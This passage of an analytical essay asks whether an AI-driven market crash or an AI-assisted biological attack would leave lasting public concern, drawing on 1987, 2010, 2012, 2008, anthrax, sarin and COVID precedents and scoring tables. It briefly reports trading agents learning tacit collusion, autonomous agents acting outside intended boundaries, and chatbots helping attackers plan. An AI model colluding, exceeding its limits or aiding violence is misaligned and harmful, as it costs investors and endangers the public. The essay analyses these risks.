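Mint's *Recall Black Monday?* describes a simulation by four economists at the European Central Bank in which AI agents decided whether to keep their money in a mutual fund or withdraw it. As in a bank run, an investor who expects others to withdraw has a good reason to withdraw first.

The result depended on the kind of AI. *Q-learning* agents, which learn by trial and error from the rewards they receive, tended to act together, with nearly all of them staying or nearly all leaving, and they sometimes left when the state of the fund's investments didn't justify it. Agents based on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, didn't leave needlessly. But they formed different beliefs about what the others would do, so some left and some stayed, in a pattern that was hard to predict.

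This weakens the simplest version of the argument, in which everyone sells at the same moment because they use the same chatbot. A crash is still possible because real agents would also face shared risk limits and could all read the same false report. Fund withdrawals are also slower than share trading.

Central banks are now running larger tests. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, runs *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and other European central banks. The project puts language-model agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market, partly because common AI infrastructure could make investment decisions more alike. In April the Bank of England told lawmakers that its tests would focus on herding, after a parliamentary committee had accused it of a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is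 Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* quotes Breeden as saying the work will also explore whether markets need kill switches to stop trading everywhere at once.

Trading agents might also collude, as Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji had already found in a 2025 simulation that self-taught trading programs could learn to keep profits high without communicating. Such collusion would cost other investors money, but few people would notice it unless it made a crash worse.

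A single faulty agent could also do damage. In October the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned that highly autonomous agents may act "outside intended boundaries", according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

So far, few financial firms give AI that much freedom. In a survey by the Bank and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of firms used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains that these percentages come from the 105 firms that answered the full survey, so 2% is about two firms. The sample doesn't represent the whole industry, but the results fit the Bank's view that agents have a limited role in the most important financial functions.

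### What people concluded in 1987, 2010 and 2012

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage loss. Many pension funds were using *portfolio insurance*, a computerized strategy that sold stock futures (contracts whose value follows share prices) as the market fell. The strategy could protect one fund, but when many used it, their sales pushed prices down and triggered more sales.

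A presidential task force reported in less than three months and blamed much of the speed of the fall on portfolio insurance. Critics pointed out that markets had also crashed in countries where hardly anyone used it. When the economist Robert Shiller surveyed almost 900 investors just after the crash, about two-thirds preferred an explanation based on investor psychology to one based on profits or interest rates. Neither choice mentioned computers, so the result doesn't show how many people blamed them. Exchanges introduced automatic trading halts the next year. The market took about two years to regain its earlier peak, but no recession followed in that time.

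The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010 was much shorter. Share prices were already falling because of the Greek debt crisis when the Dow dropped about 600 more points in five minutes. It regained most of that within about 20 minutes. Some shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for a cent, and exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades.

Staff at two federal regulators took 147 days to publish an explanation of the May 2010 flash crash. They concluded that a mutual fund company had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth $4.1 billion, at a pace based on trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms then bought and resold the contracts among themselves as other buyers disappeared. The exchange where the futures traded objected that these sales were only 1.3% of that day's volume in the contract. In April 2015, almost five years after prices had recovered,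 British police arrested a new suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. American prosecutors accused him of contributing to the crash with large orders that he never meant to carry out.

No pollster appears to have asked the same question about computerized trading just before and after the Flash Crash. The nearest substitute is Gallup's yearly measure of stock ownership, which fell from 56% of Americans in April 2010 to 54% a year later. The drop was within the margin of error and continued a decline from 65% in 2007, so the Flash Crash had no clear effect on ownership. Ownership is also an imperfect measure of trust, because people who distrust the market may still keep their shares.

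On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital began sending out large numbers of unintended orders because staff had failed to update one of its eight servers. The firm lost about $440 million in 45 minutes and agreed to a takeover that December. Everyone knew almost at once that software was to blame. It was a disaster for the firm's shareholders and employees, but other people had little reason to remember it. An AI agent that bankrupted its own trading firm would probably be forgotten as quickly.

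### Why the anger of 2008 lasted

The 2008 financial crisis harmed people in ways that a recovery in share prices couldn't undo. Unemployment reached 10% in October 2009, and millions of families lost their homes. Congress authorized $700 billion to rescue the financial system, and the insurer AIG paid $165 million in bonuses in March 2009, after the government had saved it from collapse. Protesters were still angry enough to occupy a park near Wall Street in September 2011.

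In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in banks fell from 41% in 2007 to 21% in 2012. By 2017, almost nine years after the crisis, it had recovered only to 32%, so 9 of the 20 percentage points lost (45%) had not returned. Other banking scandals, such as the fake accounts at Wells Fargo, may have slowed the recovery.

Software was also involved in the 2008 financial crisis. Banks and rating agencies relied on mathematical models that badly underestimated how many mortgages could fail at the same time. But the Occupy Wall Street protesters were there because of the bankers and the bailouts, and few people outside finance learned what was wrong with the models.

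A brief crash caused by AI trading would therefore probably fade from public memory before investigators had explained it. A crash that led to a recession could keep people angry for a decade, but they would have many others to blame, including the trading firms, the regulators, the central bank and the president, all of whom would be easier to picture than AI.

A slump in AI shares may be more likely to leave a grievance like the one after the 2008 financial crisis. Nvidia owns shares in some of its customers and lends them money, so trouble at one company could spread to others. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". If governments rescued AI companies while other people lost their jobs, the public could resent the industry as it resented banks after 2008. But that anger would be about money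 and favoritism, and might not make anyone more worried about what AI systems can do.

### Why blame might come quickly this time

These precedents may be misleading because AI is already unpopular, whereas few people had strong feelings about portfolio insurance or trading programs before they failed. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in June, more than half of Americans said they feared that someone in their household would lose a job to AI. By September, nearly three in four thought technology companies were doing too little to prevent harm, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). People who already believe AI threatens their jobs may also blame it for the loss of their savings, without waiting 147 days for regulators to explain the crash.

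Many people would also see losses in their own accounts. The ten largest companies make up about 40% of the S&P 500, compared with 29% at the peak of the dot-com bubble, according to Hindustan Times' *AI stock sell-off puts US retirement savings at risk*. Workers who spread their retirement savings over several funds may own the same technology companies in all of them. If a crash caused by AI trading hit those companies hardest, these workers could feel cheated both by the trading and by their technology stocks.

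The University of Michigan's consumer survey somewhat supports this view. Its director said in August that at least one in ten respondents brought up the economic effects of AI or data centers unprompted, mostly in negative terms. That is far more than the share who name AI as the country's top problem, although people taking a survey about the economy are already thinking about money. The November results, reported in Infobae's *Una encuesta de la Universidad de Michigan detectó ansiedad de los estadounidenses* (2026), show growing anxiety about an AI bubble.

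But the cost of living worried people more, and 57% said unprompted that high prices had eroded their standard of living. Confidence fell 5% among people with the largest stock holdings and rose among households with low and middling wealth. The interviews ended on November 2, three days before the big fall, so they can't show how people reacted to it. They suggest that share prices worry the wealthy most. The richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of household-owned shares, so many people would feel a crash only if they lost work because of it.

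Existing anger could easily lead the public to blame mainly AI in the first week. It is less likely to sustain that blame for a year, because politicians would have their own reasons to blame someone else, as Trump did within hours on November 5.

### How a market crash scores

The first row shows the rating for this incident type, assuming that AI trading causes a one-day fall like the one in 1987, prices take about two years to recover, and no recession follows.

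| Version | Scale | Visibility | Attributability | Victim profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-day crash with a slow recovery | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3.25 | 3.1 |
| Flash crash that reverses within the hour | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Crash followed by a deep recession | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.75 | 3.6 |

Scale scores 5 in the first row because a fall of that size would cost investors trillions of dollars. Many of them would recover their losses by waiting, so a 4 is defensible and would lower the means to 3.0 and 2.9. Visibility scores 3 because people could check their balances but news outlets would have little to show except charts. Victim profile scores 3 because savers are blameless but mostly anonymous, and the wealthiest would lose the most.

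Attributability is again the rating most open to dispute. A flash crash scores higher on it because prices that collapse and recover within minutes suggest a machine fault, while a long fall has many plausible economic causes. If regulators could publish the agents' records within days and show that the agents all made the same mistake, a 3 would be reasonable in the first row, which would raise the means to 3.5 and 3.4.

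## Would an AI-assisted biological attack cause lasting concern?

A biological attack could kill thousands of people, and it is the only one of the eight types that people are likely to both dread intensely and find very unfamiliar. AI is not known to have helped anyone carry out such an attack. The closest precedent for the public's reaction is the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which worried a minority of Americans for about a year but led to changes in government that lasted much longer. It is much less certain whether people would connect a similar attack with AI, because AI would help with the planning, which the public would not see.

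### How much AI can help

The largest public experiment found little evidence that AI helps beginners. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attempted tasks that model the production of a virus. Half were randomly assigned to use leading chatbots as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

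So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. The results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group.

The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are more capable. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

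### The anthrax letters and a year of moderate worry

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. *Demand for Prophylaxis after Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax Cases, 2001* (Belongia, Kieke and colleagues, 2005) reports that doctors identified 22 cases between October 4 and November 20, five of them fatal. The dead included two postal workers in Washington and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut, so ordinary people also had reason to fear their mail.

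How many people were worried depended heavily on what the poll asked. Government Executive's *Americans satisfied with government response to anthrax threat* (2001) cites a mid-October poll in which 65% were worried about anthrax in the mail system. Time's *Americans Concerned But Not Panicked* describes a November poll in which 49% were concerned that they or their family would be exposed. *Public Response to the Anthrax Threats* (Blendon, Benson and colleagues, 2001) reports that in late October only 25% were worried about catching anthrax from opening mail at home or work, compared with 56% in households with a postal worker.

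Gallup's *West Nile Virus Stirs More Public Fear Than Anthrax* (2002) provides the best trend data. In October 2001, 34% of Americans were very or somewhat worried that they or a family member would be exposed to anthrax. The figure was still 33% in late November and had fallen only to 27% by September 2002.

Nobody asked the question before the letters, so we can't calculate exactly how much of the rise in worry lasted. If nobody had been worried before, 79% of the rise (27 ÷ 34) remained after 11 months. If 20% had already been worried, only 50% remained, or (27 − 20) ÷ (34 − 20). Either figure would be high, but the worry was mild to begin with, as only 7% were very worried in October 2001 and 6% a year later.

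Fear of terrorism in general was less stable. It peaked at 59% on October 5 and 6, just after the first anthrax case became public, and Gallup recorded 43% by mid-October. The anthrax case may not have caused the whole peak, because officials at first suggested that the victim might have been infected naturally, and the United States was about to attack Afghanistan.

People also seem not to have become more worried as they came to see exposure as more likely. Gallup found that the share who thought their family was likely to be exposed rose from 20% to 29% between mid-October and early November, but worry stayed the same. Confidence in medicine may have helped limit worry. In the survey by Blendon and colleagues, 78% thought they would probably survive the inhaled form of the disease with proper treatment. People would not have that reassurance if an attack used a disease that doctors couldn't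 treat.

Many people changed their behavior, at least briefly. More than half of Americans took at least one precaution, most often when opening mail, but only 13% took three or more. *Fear of Bioterrorism and Implications for Public Health Preparedness* (Dworkin, Ma and Golash, 2003) reports that worried residents and officials in Illinois sent 1,496 environmental samples to state laboratories, and all tested negative. An AI-assisted attack would probably set off similar false alarms, which would keep it in the local news in places that were not attacked.

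### Laws and budgets that outlasted the worry

The anthrax letters changed institutions more than they changed public opinion. Hughes and Gerberding, both senior officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, wrote a year later in *Anthrax Bioterrorism* (2002) that the attack had changed public health forever. In May 2002 Congress passed a law that tightened control over laboratories holding dangerous germs and toxins. In 2004 it set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for vaccines and treatments through Project BioShield. The Postal Service also began irradiating mail addressed to federal offices in Washington and continued long after the last anthrax letter.

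Some of this would have happened without the letters, because the September 11 attacks had already made Congress willing to spend on almost any defense against terrorism. But in a CBS News poll that autumn, 53% of respondents said the government had not done enough to prepare for a biological attack, and 35% said it had.

Despite the new spending, the share of Americans confident that the health system was ready for a biological, chemical or nuclear attack fell from 53% in 2002 to 39% in 2004, according to FMLink's *Survey reports public drop in confidence* (2004). In a Hart/Teeter survey from the same period, 48% put bioterrorism among the one or two forms of attack that worried them most. But respondents were only comparing kinds of terrorism, and terrorism as a whole later almost vanished from Americans' lists of top problems. The agencies and stockpiles remained, as Anthony Downs predicted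 for the last stage of his issue-attention cycle.

### Nearly seven years to name a culprit

While the culprit was unknown, Americans disagreed about who had sent the anthrax letters. In late November 2001, 48% thought the senders were not US citizens and 40% thought they were, according to Gallup's *Concern About Anthrax Exposure Remains Low*. Among people with a high school education or less, almost twice as many suspected foreigners as suspected US citizens. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell reminded the United Nations of the letters while making the case for war against Iraq, although Iraq had not sent them.

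Investigators also had trouble identifying the attacker. In 2002 the attorney general publicly called Steven Hatfill, a former army researcher, a "person of interest". The government paid him about $5.8 million in 2008 to settle his lawsuit, and cleared him. That summer Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory in Maryland, died by suicide as prosecutors prepared to charge him. The FBI closed the case in February 2010 and concluded that Ivins had acted alone. A year later, a panel of the National Academy of Sciences said the scientific evidence by itself could not prove where the spores came from.

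By the time the FBI named Ivins, Congress had already passed its laws and most people had stopped following the case. Ivins worked in government research on dangerous germs, so the story could have become a scandal about that research. Some critics pointed out that the new spending gave more people access to the germs, but no large public campaign against the research followed. If an investigator reported years after an attack that a chatbot had helped the attacker, the public might be just as slow to reconsider the attack.

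News coverage also tied anthrax to terrorism for decades. *Stigmatizing bioterrorism as a public health concern* (Dabezies, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) sorted the subjects of 20,054 newspaper articles from 1979 to 2023 into 20 groups. The terrorism, disease, weapons and law enforcement groups together accounted for about 80% of the articles. This is partly because the search looked for articles that mentioned anthrax together with "attack" or "bioweapon". But the coverage did not concentrate on laboratory security, even though articles about attacks could have done so.

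### The sarin attack in Tokyo

On March 20, 1995, members of the religious group Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on five subway trains in Tokyo. They killed 13 people, and a fourteenth victim died in 2020 after 25 years of illness. Thousands more needed treatment. Sarin is a chemical, so it couldn't spread from person to person as some diseases can, but like a disease, it could expose people on an ordinary commute to a danger they couldn't see.

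Police identified the culprit much faster than in the anthrax case. They raided Aum's buildings two days after the attack and arrested its leader, Shoko Asahara, in May. The Japanese public could then follow the case for 23 years, through a series of trials and the execution of Asahara and 12 followers in 2018. The government still monitors Aum's successors under a 1999 law covering groups that have committed mass murder.

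People directed their anger at Aum and, to some extent, at new religious groups in general. Aum had recruited trained scientists, and Japanese commentators asked why they had joined, but few concluded that chemistry needed tighter limits. No pollster seems to have asked the same question before and after the attack, so these trials and laws are only indirect evidence of how long ordinary people stayed worried.

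After an earlier Aum attack, by contrast, police and journalists suspected the wrong man. In June 1994 the group released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. The suspect was Yoshiyuki Kono, a local man whose own wife was among the most seriously injured. Many people believed he was responsible until the Tokyo attack nine months later pointed to Aum. A wrong first explanation can therefore remain popular for months, even when investigators know exactly which substance the attacker used.

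The Tokyo sarin attack also affected institutions in other countries. Partly because of it, the US Congress paid in 1996 for cities to train their emergency services for chemical and biological attacks, though most Americans had no personal reason to be afraid.

### What happened when attackers used chatbots

Police have already linked chatbots to attacks with ordinary weapons, and these cases show what happens when the public learns of a chatbot's role. On January 1, 2025, a soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck that then exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and nobody else died. Police disclosed on January 7 that he had used ChatGPT in planning the attack, according to Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025). The sheriff said it was the first such case he knew of in the United States and called it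 "a concerning moment" (MPR News, 2025).

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had supplied only information that was already public (Catalini, 2025, *Man who exploded Cybertruck outside Trump hotel in Las Vegas*). For about a week, some of the coverage focused on AI. Lazzaro (2025), in *Two misuses of popular AI tools spark the question*, asked when people should blame the tools. In the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025), experts disagreed about whether ChatGPT's role was a reason for concern. Then the subject largely disappeared. People could instead discuss the soldier's mental health, his choice of a Tesla, and a deadlier truck attack in New Orleans on the same day.

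The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 had a similar aftermath. It killed the bomber and injured four other people. About two and a half weeks later, federal authorities said he had used an AI chat program for research. They didn't name the program, so the public didn't know whose it was and no company had to answer for it. Coverage focused on his belief that people should not have children and on the man accused of supplying him with chemicals.

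These two attacks are a weak test, since neither killed anyone except the attacker. The Tumbler Ridge shooting killed eight people, and much of the anger there was directed at an AI company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny* reports that Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI within weeks, although police had also removed guns from the attacker's home and later returned them. In a poll the Angus Reid Institute (2026) published in March, 32% of Canadians wanted AI companies to report potentially illegal activity to the authorities, and another 45% wanted them to report only activity that was actually illegal.

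British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, more than seven months after the shooting. The province claims that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Later that month, an American journalist revealed some of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. The Canadian government said his report raised serious questions about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

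One difference from Las Vegas is the number of deaths. Another is that OpenAI had reviewed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account months earlier, so people could be angry about the company's decision without believing that a chatbot made the attack possible. People could be angry for the same reason after a biological attack. Digi24's *Arme biologice și otrăvuri după rețeta ChatGPT*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI blocked users who had asked ChatGPT about biological weapons but didn't tell the police. If one of those users later carried out an attack, lawyers would ask for the account records within days.

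More cases are likely. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), a report from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, identifies at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. In one of them, most details were still secret when Montreal police alleged that a teenager had used AI. If police routinely announce alleged AI use this early, the public will hear about a chatbot's role much sooner than it did after Palm Springs. Repeated cases could lead people to blame chatbots more, as happened with Tesla's Autopilot, or to find their use as unremarkable as an attacker's use of a phone.

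### COVID-19 and a cause that stayed in dispute

All these attackers left a crime scene, but a disease outbreak might not. Scientists might be unable to agree on whether people caused it, as has happened with COVID-19.

In a Pew Research Center survey in March 2020, 43% of Americans thought the COVID-19 virus had most likely come about naturally and 29% thought it had come from a laboratory. By early 2023, 66% told YouGov that a laboratory origin in China was definitely or probably true, including 85% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats. The questions differed, so the rise is only approximate, but it happened without decisive new evidence. US intelligence agencies remained divided, and most of those that took a side had low confidence.

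Most people who believed that Covid-19 came from a laboratory didn't campaign for safer laboratories. They argued mainly about China, public health officials and which party had been right. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for research that could make viruses more dangerous. A disputed cause can therefore still change policy, though in this case it took a sympathetic president and more than five years from the start of the outbreak.

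An AI-assisted epidemic could be harder still to explain, because people would have to accept four claims: that someone released the disease deliberately, that investigators had found the right person, that this person used AI, and that the attack would have failed without it. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of people accept the first claim, and 80% of those who accept each claim also accept the next. Then about 41% (0.8⁴) would accept all four and blame AI. If only half of those who accepted the first three claims also accepted the fourth, the share would fall to about 26%.

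A company would defend itself at the last step, probably by repeating OpenAI's argument from Las Vegas. It could also cite the trial by Hong and colleagues, which compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The defense would be weaker if the attacker had used a newer model, or if the seized conversations showed the chatbot correcting mistakes the attacker could not have fixed alone. If the attacker had run a freely available model on a home computer, no company would have records to hand over.

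### Fear of AI, or fear of disease and terrorists?

There is a good case that a large attack would affect opinion more than any other AI incident. Everyone in the country could imagine being a victim, and isolation, illness and grief would remind people of the attack for months. The public would also already be more suspicious of AI than it was of laboratories in 2020. Earlier warnings would make it hard for companies or governments to say that nobody had seen the danger. In November 2026, *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reported that federal investigators posing as ordinary users had got help from four leading chatbots.

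If AI's role became clear in the first days, the attack could become the kind of warning shot that people who work on AI risks expect. It would confirm a danger they have described for years. A proposal would also be ready, since developers and governments already test models for this risk. John Kingdon thought a disaster could open a policy window under these conditions.

But the precedents suggest that the public wouldn't mainly blame AI. People worried about terrorism and the mail after the anthrax letters, about a cult after the sarin attack, and about disease, China and the government after COVID-19. In each case they already had a culprit or a danger in mind that was easier to picture than the technology involved. After an AI-assisted attack, most would probably also think first of terrorists or a foreign enemy, and they would be partly right, because someone would have chosen to carry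 it out. In the message test with 1,063 Americans, warnings about AI and weapons of mass destruction were only modestly persuasive, which suggests that many people don't yet connect the two.

Officials could link the attack to AI even if the public did not. They could restrict what chatbots say about biology, or require companies to report suspicious users, without first persuading a majority that AI was essential to the attack. A small attack might therefore lead to permanent rules for AI companies while most people remembered it as terrorism.

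### How biological attacks score

A "biological attack" could be small or large, so the two need separate places in the ranking. The small attack is modeled on the anthrax letters, with five deaths and 17 other people ill. The large one kills at least 1,000 people. In both, investigators find out about AI's role only weeks or months later, from a seized device or a company's records.

| Version | Scale | Visibility | Attributability | Victim profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
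| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small attack | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Large attack | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4.25 | 4.0 |

The small attack scores 3 for scale because five deaths is closer by ratio to ten than to one. Visibility scores 4 because cameras could show the victims' families and workers in protective suits, but not the germ. In the large attack, most people would experience the disruption directly.

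The attributability score makes the most difference. If police published the attacker's AI conversations within days, and they showed that AI had solved problems the attacker could not, a 4 would be reasonable. The means would rise to 4.0 and 3.9 for the small attack and to 4.75 and 4.7 for the large one. If scientists never agreed on whether the outbreak was deliberate, a 1 would be more realistic. The large attack would then have means of 4.0 and 3.3, even though it killed just as many people.
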